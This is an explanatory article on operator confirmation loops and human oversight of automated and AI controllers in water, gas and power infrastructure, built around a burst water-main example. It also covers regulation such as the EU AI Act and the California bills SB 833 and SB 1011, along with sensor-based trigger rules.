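# Operator acknowledgement loops for autonomous actions on physical infrastructure

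## What an acknowledgement loop is

An operator acknowledgement loop makes an automated system wait for a person's confirmation before it takes a sensitive physical action, such as closing a water main or opening a circuit breaker. "Operator" here means whoever is on duty with authority over the equipment, not the company that owns it. In a full loop, the system proposes an action, pauses, gets an answer, acts or stands down, and then checks the result. Power, gas and water companies, process plants and railways have used such loops for decades. Interest in them has revived because artificial intelligence (AI) systems now propose actions in settings where people or fixed logic used to decide.

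### The equipment

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and operate physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries, sorts OT into levels. The lowest level contains field devices, including sensors that measure conditions such as pressure or flow and actuators that move parts such as a valve's gate. The next level contains controllers, small industrial computers that read the sensors and regulate a process automatically. Above the controllers is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the system a control room uses to read remote sensors and send commands.

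Automatic protection is separate from this chain. It is a simple, independent device or circuit that acts without human approval when a measurement crosses a hard limit. A mechanical example is a relief valve that opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. The automatic emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, known as a scram, also does not wait for permission. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010), a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory and the US nuclear regulator, says that people should in general be in charge of automation and able to redirect or stop it. It also says that some actions should be automated because people cannot perform them reliably in the time available. An acknowledgement loop is for actions that leave time to ask an operator, so it cannot replace automatic protection.

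### The six steps

To see how the loop works, suppose that at two in the morning the pressure starts to fall in a water main that supplies one district of a city. A controller infers that the pipe has burst and proposes closing a large valve upstream. This would stop the leak, but it would also cut off the water to a hospital further along the main.

The loop has six steps: sense, propose, pause, answer, execute and verify. The last five all depend on sensing. The controller has only a handful of pressure and flow readings, and a failing sensor can produce much the same numbers as a broken pipe.

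The controller uses those readings to form a proposal, which must state the exact action and the reason for it, such as which valve to move, and to what position. An operator cannot sensibly authorise "a response to low pressure", because that could mean almost anything by the time the equipment moves.

The controller then holds the command back. It may adjust pump speeds all night without an operator's acknowledgement, but an action must wait when it meets a condition called a trigger, which can lie in the sensor data or in the action itself. Here the hospital's involvement is the trigger. Only the command is paused, so the sensors keep taking readings and water keeps running out of the pipe.

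The operator then reviews the proposal and the evidence for it, perhaps telephones somebody, and confirms or refuses. The operator may also fail to answer, so the designers need a timeout default, a rule for what the system does when the allowed time runs out. Engineers treat the person's part in such a loop as something that can fail. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, an international standard for process plants, requires designers who make a human action part of a safety system to specify the action's availability and reliability and include both in the system's performance calculations (IEC, 2003).

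If the operator confirms, the controller executes the action. Some equipment requires two commands for this, one to reserve the device and one to move it, which is called select-before-operate. If the operator refuses, the controller does not move the valve.

Verification completes the loop, because a valve may not close when commanded. It may jam halfway. Or it may close fully while the pressure upstream keeps falling, which would suggest that the break is somewhere else and that the hospital has lost its water unnecessarily. The controller has to read the valve's position and the pressures on both sides, and send the operator a new proposal if they do not fit the expected result. Some of this evidence comes late. In a 1983 text on supervisory control, the National Academies noted that in power stations and chemical or oil plants, many minutes or hours may pass after a control action before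 most of the response is complete. Pressure in a water main can change much faster, but a check made too early can still miss a failure.

### Acknowledgement, confirmation, veto and supervision

The term "acknowledgement loop" can be confusing because control rooms already use "acknowledge" for something much weaker than permission. EEMUA's *Acknowledge*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the operator action that indicates recognition of a new alarm. Rockwell Automation's *Acknowledge alarms*, a page in a vendor's manual, states that acknowledging an alarm does not correct its cause and shows only that an operator is aware of it. The manual also explains how to select several alarms and acknowledge them together with one button.

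The OPC Foundation's *Acknowledgeable Conditions*, part of a widely used standard for exchanging industrial data, allows a server to acknowledge an alarm automatically, for example when the condition behind it disappears. So a log in which every alarm is acknowledged is weak evidence that a person looked at each one.

In an acknowledgement loop, a confirmation is the operator's authorisation of one specific proposed action. In the water-main case, the operator might acknowledge the low-pressure alarm at once so the rest of the shift knows somebody has seen it, but the valve moves only when the operator confirms the proposal to close it.

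The word "confirm" also has a second meaning. In the OPC Foundation's model, an operator acknowledges that a motor is running hot, reduces its load, and then calls a function named Confirm to report that the corrective action has been taken. In an acknowledgement loop, the confirmation comes before the action and allows it to go ahead. The standard's dialog condition, a separate type for messages that require an answer, is closer to this kind of confirmation. An engineer who builds a loop on top of an existing alarm system and reuses its "confirm" button could easily give that button two incompatible meanings.

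With a veto window, the system announces what it is about to do, waits for a set period, and acts unless a person objects. If the controller announces that the valve will close in five minutes, an operator who is dealing with another fault, or who never sees the message, has in effect allowed the hospital's supply to be cut off. If the system required confirmation instead, the same inattention would leave the valve open, at least until a timeout default applied. A veto window is therefore a poor way to find out whether anyone agrees with an action, but it makes sense where delay usually does more damage than a mistaken action.

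Under supervision, the system acts without waiting for the operator, who watches and steps in if something goes wrong. In the water-main case, the operator would learn from the screen that the valve had already shut, and could decide only whether to reopen it.

O'Hara and colleagues place some of these arrangements on a five-level scale from manual work to autonomous operation. Confirmation corresponds to operation by consent, in which automation performs a task when operators direct it to and operators approve its actions. Supervision corresponds to autonomous operation, in which operators monitor and provide backup "if necessary, feasible, and permitted". Between these levels is operation by exception, in which the automation acts alone until it meets specified situations, when operators must approve the critical decisions. This describes the water-main controller fairly well, since it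 runs the pumps alone but needs approval to operate the big valve. The veto window has no level of its own on the scale. It resembles operation by exception, but lets a critical decision proceed without approval if no operator objects.

The levels describe a system at a given moment. The paper's example is a computerised procedure that normally runs a sequence of steps and then stops for the operator, but operators can switch it to a mode where they control each step themselves. A utility could likewise let its controller close small valves under supervision and require confirmation for large ones.

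### Waiting is also a decision

The controller pauses because a person may have information it lacks. The operator of the water main might know that a fire crew has just opened several hydrants, which would explain the falling pressure without a burst, or that the hospital is handling an emergency and cannot lose its supply without warning. The operator can then stop a wrong closure before it cuts off the hospital's water.

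Safety engineers are cautious in estimating how often people catch such errors. Rajeshkumar M. (2026) explains in a trade article, *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, that when engineers count an operator's response to an alarm as a layer of protection, they typically credit it with reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, which means they assume the response fails at least one time in ten. Judging a machine's proposal is a somewhat different task from responding to an alarm, but the figure gives no reason to treat a human answer as a guarantee.

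The argument against pausing is that the physical process continues while the system waits. If the pipe really has burst, water keeps washing soil from under the road while the valve stays open. Leaving it open is a choice with consequences, just as closing it would be. Requiring acknowledgement to prevent a wrong action therefore adds some risk of acting too late.

Two concepts help determine how long a process can safely wait for an answer. The first is process safety time. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry that draws on an international standard, defines it as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function is not performed. Detecting the fault, getting an answer and moving the valve must all happen within this period, and engineers divide the time among these steps in a time budget.

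Definitions of process safety time differ. EEMUA counts it from the fault, while Rajeshkumar M. counts it from the detection of the deviation. If the pipe breaks at 2:00, the controller detects the fall in pressure at 2:06, and the road gives way at 2:40, the process safety time is forty minutes by EEMUA's definition and thirty-four by the other. An operator who has heard "forty minutes" and counts from the alarm will expect to have until 2:46, six minutes after the road has collapsed. On a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis (2025), a member of the committee responsible for IEC 61511 complained that people often use the term wrongly and said that a new one had become necessary. It is safer to count from the fault, as EEMUA does, and subtract the time that detection takes.

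On either count, some processes are too fast for a person to act in time. Rajeshkumar M. gives the example of a ten-second process safety time, at which manual action is no longer feasible and automation becomes mandatory.

The other concept is the safe state, a condition in which the equipment can be left without causing harm. Where one exists and is quick to reach, the system can bring the equipment to rest and then ask the operator. A stopped conveyor belt, for example, can usually be left for as long as the operator needs. But IEC notes in its definition that in some situations a safe state exists only while the process is under continuous control, which may have to last indefinitely. This matters for infrastructure because a system in that position has to keep regulating the process while it waits for an answer.

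Some processes have no safe state, and the water main comes close to being one of them. Leaving the valve open lets the burst keep undermining the road, while closing it cuts off the hospital's water from the main. Neither position is sure to avoid harm, so the usual engineering approach of failing towards safety doesn't make clear what the controller should do during the pause.

### Why AI has enlarged the question

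With fixed logic, much of the approval happens in advance. An engineer writes a rule that closes the valve when the pressure stays below a certain value for a minute, and colleagues can read it, argue over the value and test the rule before anyone connects it to the valve. A learned model that weighs dozens of readings has no comparably short rule to read. The people responsible can test the model on past cases, but they cannot inspect in advance every proposal it might make, so part of the approval moves to the moment of action, when there is less time.

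Such models are already moving closer to the equipment. CISA reports that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, while large language models, which work with text, typically remain in business networks further from the machinery. It defines AI agents as software that can make decisions and initiate actions autonomously. It urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Puisa, Artioli and Nelson (2025) compare the change to the arrival of basic software algorithms in safety-critical industries in the 1980s. They do not expect fully autonomous control of nuclear power plants soon, but they think AI-based automation will probably take on more responsibility there, with people still able to take control when necessary.

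Developers of purely digital agents have developed a similar mechanism. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build software around language models, lists human oversight and approval gates among the dimensions of that software's design. One of its examples is an agent that writes a feature, runs the tests and submits the change to the project. A change like that can usually wait overnight for approval, but the condition of the burst main will change within minutes, so the proposed action may no longer be suitable by the time the operator answers.

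## Which actions must wait for a person

The controller in the water-main case pauses because somebody decided in advance that a valve feeding a hospital should not close without an operator's agreement. The utility has to make a similar decision about every action the controller can take. If too few actions wait, a bad proposal reaches the equipment before anyone sees it, but if too many do, the operator spends the night confirming small pump adjustments and a proposal to cut off a hospital looks like all the others.

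### Six criteria

Engineers can start with severity, meaning the worst plausible harm if the action turns out to be wrong. A pump that runs slightly too fast wastes electricity, but closing the wrong valve could cut off a hospital's water, which may stop dialysis and reduce pressure in the sprinklers. Most valve closures do no harm, so an average over all of them would hide the rare one that does severe harm. SB 833, a 2025 California bill on AI in critical infrastructure, would have required state agencies to look every year for risks that could lead to mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 833*, 2025). A utility could use a similar threshold to sort actions.

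Engineers should judge how reversible an action is by how long it takes to restore the service, which may be far longer than it takes to reverse the command. For example, an operator can reopen a closed water valve, but while the pressure is low, dirty water can seep into the pipe through cracks. The utility may then have to flush and test the main before anyone drinks from it. Reopening a large valve too quickly can also send a pressure surge down the pipe and break it somewhere else.

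Unlike the other criteria, speed determines whether an action can wait for a person at all. When the process safety time is too short for a person to answer, engineers have to rely on automatic protection or change the plant so that the process unfolds more slowly, for example by adding storage. The AI can also cause delays. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that this matters more when the AI takes an active part in control.

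An ordinary action can be lethal when people are nearby. Re-energising a power line is usually routine, but it can kill a repair crew who believe the line is dead. Process sensors rarely show where people are, and a controller that reads only pressures and flows cannot detect someone inside a valve chamber. An action whose safety depends on where people are should wait for an operator who can find out, even if it otherwise seems mild.

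The number of customers affected is the easiest criterion to measure. *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026) describes an early version of SB 1011, a 2026 California bill on automated systems in power and gas utilities. That version would have required a report within 24 hours if such a system caused an outage for more than 500 customers. But a hospital counts as one customer, so a rule based on numbers alone would rank it below a street of holiday homes. A utility needs a separate list of customers whose supply is especially important.

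The last criterion is whether the action disables a protection. Switching off an alarm or raising the pressure at which a pump trips moves nothing and inconveniences nobody, and an operator can undo it in seconds. By the other five criteria it looks harmless. But it removes the device that would have caught the next fault, including a fault in the controller's own reasoning. The first version of SB 1011 put changes to alarms, interlocks and operating limits in the same high-risk category as changes to valve positions. (An interlock is a device that blocks one action until some other condition holds.)

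### From criteria to tiers

A utility can turn these criteria into five tiers:

| Tier | What the controller does | Example | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Acts and keeps a log | Adjusting a pump's speed within pre-approved limits | Small effect, quickly undone |
| Act and notify | Acts, then tells the operator at once | Cutting power to a line with a fault | Delay feeds the fault, and power can return within moments |
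| Veto window | Announces the action and proceeds unless the operator objects | Switching from an overheating pump to its standby | Delay ruins the pump, and a mistaken switch costs little |
| Wait for confirmation | Holds the command until the operator confirms it | Closing the water main that feeds the hospital | Severe harm if wrong, slow to undo, and minutes are available |
| Never automate | Has no means of taking the action | Bypassing the overpressure protection on a gas pipeline | Removes the defence against the next fault |

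The most serious criterion should set the tier, with speed as a separate check on whether that tier is workable. Averaging the scores would be a mistake. The hospital valve affects few customers and probably has nobody standing next to it, and those low scores would dilute the one that matters.

An action's tier depends on where it is taken. A valve of the same size that supplies only a park's irrigation might be in the "act and notify" tier. Doubtful sensor readings or a bad simulation result may also move an action up a tier. Fixed rules outside the learned model should assign the tiers, because the error that leads the model to propose the wrong valve could also lead it to rate that valve as unimportant.

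For actions near the border between acting and waiting, some simple arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the probability that a proposal is wrong, *W* the harm a wrong action would do, *c* the chance that the operator catches the mistake, and *D* the extra harm from delay when the proposal is right. Waiting does more good than harm if

*p* × *c* × *W* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

Suppose that one in five proposals to close the main is wrong, that a wrong closure causes 100 units of harm, and that waiting for an answer during a real burst causes 5. If the operator catches half the mistakes, waiting prevents an average of 10 units of harm per proposal and causes 4. If the operator catches only one in ten, waiting prevents 2 and still causes 4. The break-even point is a catch rate of one in five. This calculation leaves out operators wrongly refusing good closures, which would count further against waiting,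 and a utility will rarely know any of these numbers well. Still, an engineer cannot choose a tier from the equipment alone, because the benefit of waiting depends on how well operators check.

### What the security agencies advise

CISA and its partners, including the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), advise infrastructure companies to limit active AI control of operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. They are more lenient about passive systems, which only make recommendations, and suggest that companies feed those recommendations into their existing change-approval process.

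For AI that actively updates control logic, the agencies want more points at which a person intervenes. A safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the state of the equipment could trigger the intervention. The agencies do not ask for a person to approve every output, and their approach fits a tiered scheme well. Changing control logic has wider effects than taking a single action, because an operator who confirms a new rule for closing a valve may be authorising hundreds of closures, most of them on someone else's shift. A utility that lets its controller propose new rules should put them in a higher tier than the individual actions they produce.

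The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because these models can invent plausible but false information. The tier table does not reflect this advice, since it sorts actions by their consequences, regardless of what kind of software proposes them.

The agencies also say that any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and that companies should set the performance and safety thresholds below which it does so. In the water-main case, the pumps might return to ordinary pressure regulators while a person took over the large valves. The pumps would need conventional automation because one operator on a night shift cannot regulate a city's pumps by hand. Manual operation requires people who remember how to do it, and the agencies warn that reliance on AI can erode those skills.

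The agencies state that their document imposes no requirements, and they leave companies to decide which actions must wait for a person.

### The European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The requirement does not yet apply to these infrastructure uses.

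The act's preamble describes a "safety component" of infrastructure narrowly, as one that directly protects the infrastructure, or people and property, but is not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A controller that isolates burst pipes would probably qualify, but one that only trims pump speeds to save electricity might not.

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. That last requirement is hard to meet for the water main, which has no clear safe state.

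Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action on infrastructure in advance. It imposes a more general duty of human oversight on systems that control equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter, and generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. *SB 833* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) cites the EU act as a precedent for keeping a human in the loop, but the Californian bill would have gone further by requiring approval before execution.

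The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

### California's two bills

State senator Jerry McNerney tried twice to write prior approval into California law. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) show that the bill began as a declaration of intent to prohibit AI from making or executing a plan on critical infrastructure. A later draft instead required state agencies to have a person monitor the system in real time and approve any plan or action before execution. It exempted existing automated systems if oversight would cause an "immediate pause" that destabilised them.

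The July 2025 amendments broadened the exception. If an agency's own oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the operation of the AI system, the agency could periodically review the system's past actions instead. Some exception was unavoidable, since no one can approve every adjustment to a pump. But the test was based only on disruption to the AI system, not on the harm a wrong action might do to the public. Any approval step disrupts a system designed to act continuously, so an agency could have used the exception for a dangerous action as easily as for a trivial one. A test based on severity and reversibility would have been harder to apply too broadly.

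The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 and an Assembly policy committee approved it 15 to 0, according to *CA SB833* (2025), a record from the legislative tracker LegiScan. It then stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which held it again on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters.

McNerney introduced SB 1011 in February 2026, after the first bill had stalled (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*). It covered electricity and gas utilities, and the original version was stricter than SB 833. That version would have required a person to approve every output of a high-risk automated system, and a licensed engineer to approve any output that amounted to an engineering decision. It would have barred utilities from using high-risk systems that could execute actions independently. Utilities would also have had to test automated systems for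 18 months, or for another period the regulator set, with a person approving every change.

The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications pointed out that the bill's definition of a high-risk system included automatic reclosers, which cut power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault clears. The definition also included automatic shut-off valves on gas pipelines, some of which work with seismic sensors to stop the flow in an earthquake. Utilities installed both as safety devices that could act without waiting for a person. The committee warned that the bill might prevent utilities from using them, and suggested amendments.

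A later analysis under the same title by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee (2026) describes the rewritten bill. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's private utilities, would set standards for AI by 1 January 2028. The standards would have to include human review and approval for AI that performs an act that "could directly and foreseeably result in" physical harm, an outage or an effect on public safety. These conditions are close to a list of engineering criteria, but they leave out reversibility and speed.

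The same version would have required reviewers to have relevant expertise and enough time and information to evaluate the output. They could have rejected it without penalty, and the utility could not have designed the work so that rejection was impractical. Utilities would also have had to show that they employed enough reviewers to review the output properly. These conditions address the catch rate in the arithmetic above, which a requirement for approval alone does not.

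By May, the bill's test for which AI needed human approval had become vaguer. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026), in a third analysis with the same title, summarises the test as covering AI that is high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material operational impact. The office suggests that the regulator might have to judge uses of AI case by case. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request, without a floor vote.

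Both bills ended with the legislative session. The Legislature adjourned on 1 September 2026 and will take no more action on that session's bills, according to *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026), a notice from RCRC, an association of rural counties. Neither bill would have governed the water-main controller. SB 833 named water systems as critical infrastructure but applied only to state agencies, and a city's water utility is a local body. SB 1011 covered only electricity and gas.

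### Montana

Montana passed the Right to Compute Act, but it does not require anyone to approve an action. As introduced, the bill required "shutdown capabilities" for critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system, according to the title of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). The company or agency deploying the AI would have had to be able to disable its control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". MultiState's policy newsletter *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) quotes that clause and reports that legislators removed it before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025.

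The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The deployer must consider a recognised framework when developing the policy, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

The deleted duty would not have stopped the AI from closing the wrong valve, because it let people take over only after they noticed a problem. It was closer to the fallback CISA recommends than to a confirmation. Still, it would have required a working capability that an inspector could test by asking the utility to switch the AI off and run the pumps without it. A policy written after the system has gone live may describe a capability that the utility never built.

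### The dispute over prior approval

McNerney argues for requiring approval because AI can hallucinate and, without human oversight, could cause equipment failures, outages for thousands of people or threats to life. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 1011, said utilities now use AI mainly to shorten document searches but could extend it into core operational decisions without suitable governance. It said small errors in maps, records or control recommendations could then grow into serious failures. For example, an operator who checks a proposal against a wrong map will confirm the wrong valve in good faith.

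The unions also wanted to protect jobs. Some provisions of the original bill, such as 180 days' notice to labour organisations before a utility introduced a system that changed its workers' duties, have little to do with whether opening or closing a particular valve should wait for a person. The interest in jobs does not weaken the safety argument, and the two overlap on staffing, because a control room with too few people cannot review the system's actions properly.

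Opponents answered that the bills would slow down or prohibit useful automation. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the first version of SB 1011 a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at public utilities and warned that it would hamper wildfire prevention. The objection is strong for reclosers and gas shut-off valves, because they act on simple conditions within moments and an approval step would defeat their purpose.

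This argument is weaker against requiring approval for slow and severe actions, such as closing the hospital's water main. Legislators had partly conceded the point by April, when they limited the bill to AI models, but the California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the new definition would cover decades of established technology, including outage management and power-plant control systems. The objection was reasonable, because the definition covered any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by basing the rule on the action. They could require confirmation for cutting off a hospital's water, whatever software proposed it, and exempt protective devices by name.

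Cost was the other objection. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) estimated in its analysis *SB 833* that human oversight and the related assessments might cost state agencies tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to spend about $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards on six full-time positions, training and software. The state's fire agency said it already had people overseeing its AI tools but could not say what this cost. For the amended SB 1011, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses gives a much smaller estimate, in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, but it covers only the regulator's work and not what utilities would pay the people doing the reviewing.

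Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that supported both bills, replied that even a near miss could cost far more than oversight. That may be true of a disaster, but neither side estimated how often human approval would prevent one, so the cost figures do not show whether oversight is worth the expense. They do support selective approval, because every confirmation takes staff time and confirming a pump adjustment has almost no benefit.

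Organisations that classify their own systems have a reason to choose the label with fewer duties, and a fixed list of actions gives them less room to do so. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a survey in which none of the 198 state bodies that responded reported using a "high-risk" automated decision system. The committee found this difficult to reconcile with the growing use of AI in agencies that manage critical infrastructure. The survey's definition may be part of the explanation, because it concerned decisions with legal or similar effects, such as access to housing or credit, and would probably not cover a pump controller.

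### The Maeslant barrier and the case for removing the person

The Maeslant storm surge barrier in the Netherlands is the most serious challenge to the tier table, because a computer makes the decision to close it. Its two enormous gates can close the shipping channel between Rotterdam and the North Sea. Given the severity of that action and the number of people affected, it seems to call for human confirmation. There would be time for this, since forecasters can see a storm surge coming hours ahead. The designers gave the decision to a computer because they judged that people would fail more often than was acceptable for the barrier.

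The reasoning follows from how failures combine. If the gates close only when a person confirms and the machinery works, both have to succeed. With *h* as the chance that the person fails to confirm a necessary closure and *m* as the chance that the machinery fails, the chance that the barrier stays open is

1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*),

which can never be smaller than *h*. Suppose the city can accept one failure in a thousand storms. If the person failed one time in ten, the least that engineers typically assume for an operator's response to an alarm, the barrier would miss its target a hundredfold, even with perfect gates. A crew ten times as dependable would still miss it by a factor of ten. No improvement to the software or the steel could make up the difference.

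A person can still add reliability as a backup. If the computer closes the gates on its own and someone on site can close them when it does not, the barrier stays open only if both fail. If the computer fails in one storm in a hundred and the person in one in ten, both fail in one storm in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, since a storm that damages the control system can also cut the telephone lines or leave the crew exhausted. The backup also lets someone close the barrier when it should stay open.

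The argument for removing the person works for the barrier because a missed closure is far worse than an unnecessary one. A missed closure can flood a densely populated region, while an unnecessary one delays ships and temporarily blocks the river's path to the sea. The decision also rests mainly on a forecast water level, which engineers can compare with a limit they chose and tested years earlier. Removing the person helps only if the machine is dependable. If the machine fails one time in ten, the barrier's failure rate is still a hundred times its target.

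The water main case differs on each of these points. The evidence for a burst is ambiguous, and the controller cannot use any single limit to determine whether the hospital can manage without water that night. A wrong closure may be as harmful as a missed one, or worse. Requiring confirmation makes a missed closure more likely here too, but it also gives the operator a chance to stop a closure that would endanger patients.

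## Sensor patterns that trigger a pause

The controller always needs an operator's approval to close the hospital's water main, whatever the sensors read, but most of its actions are more routine. When pressure in a district falls, it speeds up the pumps within pre-approved limits without operator acknowledgement. This is usually the right response, but if a pipe has burst, faster pumps push more water out of the break and under the road. The command is the same in both cases, so the trigger for a pause must come from the sensor data.

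The examples below use invented readings from the water-main case. Normal pressure at the district's main sensor is 5 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure), and a new reading arrives every minute.

### Fixed limits

The simplest trigger compares a reading with a number. If *x* is the pressure and *L* the limit, the controller pauses when

*x* < *L*

for longer than a set time. With a limit of 3 bar and a set time of two minutes, the rule ignores the short dip that occurs when a factory starts drawing water. Engineers often add a separate reset value, such as 3.2 bar, because a pressure that hovers around 3 bar would otherwise start and cancel the pause over and over.

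An operator can understand this rule at a glance, and a technician can test it by feeding the controller a false reading. Choosing the limit is harder. At 7 a.m., when thousands of people shower, the pressure may fall further than it would during a moderate burst at 2 a.m. If the limit is low enough that the showers don't trigger a pause, the burst won't trigger one either, at least for a while. The utility can set a different limit for each hour, but then somebody has to maintain 24 limits. Changing the limit doesn't help if the sensor is stuck at 5 bar.

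### Rates of change and the US pipeline rule

A burst may show in the speed of a fall before the pressure reaches any fixed limit. With *x*₀ as the pressure at the start of an interval and *x*₁ as the pressure at the end, the controller pauses when

(*x*₀ − *x*₁) / *x*₀ > *r*,

where *r* is the largest fractional loss that the engineers consider normal. In the water-main case, the pressure drops from 5.0 bar at 2:00 to 4.3 bar at 2:06. That is well above the 3-bar limit, but it is a loss of 14% in six minutes.

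Section 192.635 of the US federal gas pipeline regulations, in the government's current online edition (eCFR), defines a "notification of potential rupture". It covers an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10% within 15 minutes, and an unexplained change in flow, pressure or equipment at a neighbouring station that may indicate such a loss. It also covers a fire, an explosion or a rapid escape of gas close to the pipeline. The notice can come from an instrument, an employee or a passer-by. The Louisiana Administrative Code repeats the federal threshold for pipelines that carry hazardous liquids or carbon dioxide.

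Gas pressure can also fall quickly for harmless reasons. The American Gas Association (2024) advises companies to consider cold weather, demand from industrial customers, electrical outages and their own work on the network, such as shutting off an alternative feed. The 10% threshold applies unless a company documents an operational need for a higher one on a section of pipe. This exception is sensible, because a section that feeds a large power station might exceed the default threshold whenever the station starts up, but raising the threshold also lets larger leaks pass as normal.

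After a notification, the company must contact the local 911 emergency centre immediately and then determine whether the pipe has ruptured, according to *Pipeline Safety Requirement of Valve Installation and Minimum Rupture Detection Standards* (2022), the final rule from the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration. Once it has identified a rupture, it must fully close the necessary rupture-mitigation valves as soon as practicable, and within 30 minutes. These are remote-control or automatic shut-off valves, which the rule requires on most new or entirely replaced onshore pipelines at least six inches across.

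PHMSA wrote the rule after two accidents in 2010. A gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, broke at 6:11 p.m. on 9 September, and the explosion killed eight people. Somebody called 911 within a minute, but the crew did not reach the first valve until 7:20, and PG&E isolated the pipe at 7:46, 95 minutes after the break. In Marshall, Michigan, Enbridge's control room received alarms within minutes of an oil pipeline rupture but took 18 hours to confirm the rupture, by which time about 800,000 gallons of crude oil had escaped. Enbridge already had remote-control valves and used them as soon as it confirmed the break.

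The 30-minute deadline runs from the identification of the rupture, not from the first notice. If confirmation counts as identification, Enbridge would have met the deadline, and PG&E might have too. California's utility regulator found that PG&E confirmed the rupture at 7:25, 21 minutes before it isolated the pipe. But PHMSA says PG&E's monitoring systems had effectively identified the rupture 95 minutes before isolation, so the result depends on which moment counts. The rule requires written procedures for identifying ruptures, but a company that reacts slowly to a sensor trigger can still lose far more time before identification than after it.

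The regulations also let a company leave a valve open for more than 30 minutes if it has shown PHMSA in advance that closing the valve would harm public safety, and has agreed on this with local emergency responders. The water utility could make a similar arrangement for the hospital's main, and agree with the hospital beforehand on how long the hospital can manage on stored water.

### Slow drift

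A rate rule can miss a large loss that builds up slowly. If the pressure falls by 9% every 15 minutes, it never crosses the 10% threshold, yet after an hour it is down by 31%. In the water main, that would leave 3.4 bar, which does not cross the fixed limit either.

A cumulative-sum test catches such losses by adding up small shortfalls. Let *m* be the expected pressure, *x*ₜ the latest reading, and *k* an allowance for ordinary noise. The controller starts a running total *S* at zero and updates it with each reading:

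*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *m* − *x*ₜ − *k*).

The system pauses when the total *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. Random noise pushes the total up and down, and the allowance *k* pulls it back towards zero. A persistent shortfall larger than *k* makes the total climb.

Suppose the readings scatter around 5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.05 bar, and the engineers set *k* to 0.025 and *h* to 0.25. A small leak lowers the average by 1%, to 4.95 bar. Each reading then adds 0.025 on average, and the test detects the leak after about ten minutes. In a pipe with no leak, the same settings would produce a false trigger roughly every 15 hours, assuming normally distributed noise and independent readings. Doubling *h* lengthens the average interval between false triggers to about three months but delays detection to about 20 minutes, which is usually a worthwhile trade-off for a leak this small.

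The test gives more false triggers on real readings than this calculation predicts, because each minute's pressure is similar to the last. It also cannot distinguish a leaking pipe from a sensor that is slowly losing its calibration. If the controller recalculates the expected pressure from recent readings, a leak that grows over several months can become part of the baseline.

### Disagreement between redundant sensors

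A utility that fits three pressure sensors at the same point can compare them. The controller takes the middle reading and pauses if another differs from it by more than a tolerance *d*:

|*x*ᵢ − median| > *d*.

Many protective systems also use the three sensors to vote. Under two-out-of-three voting, the system treats the pressure as low when at least two sensors report that it is. Let *p* be the probability that one channel (a sensor with its wiring and electronics) fails when the system needs it. The vote fails if exactly two channels fail, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or if all three fail, with probability *p*³. Together these make

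3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each channel fails one time in a hundred, the vote fails about three times in ten thousand, less than one-thirtieth as often as a single sensor.

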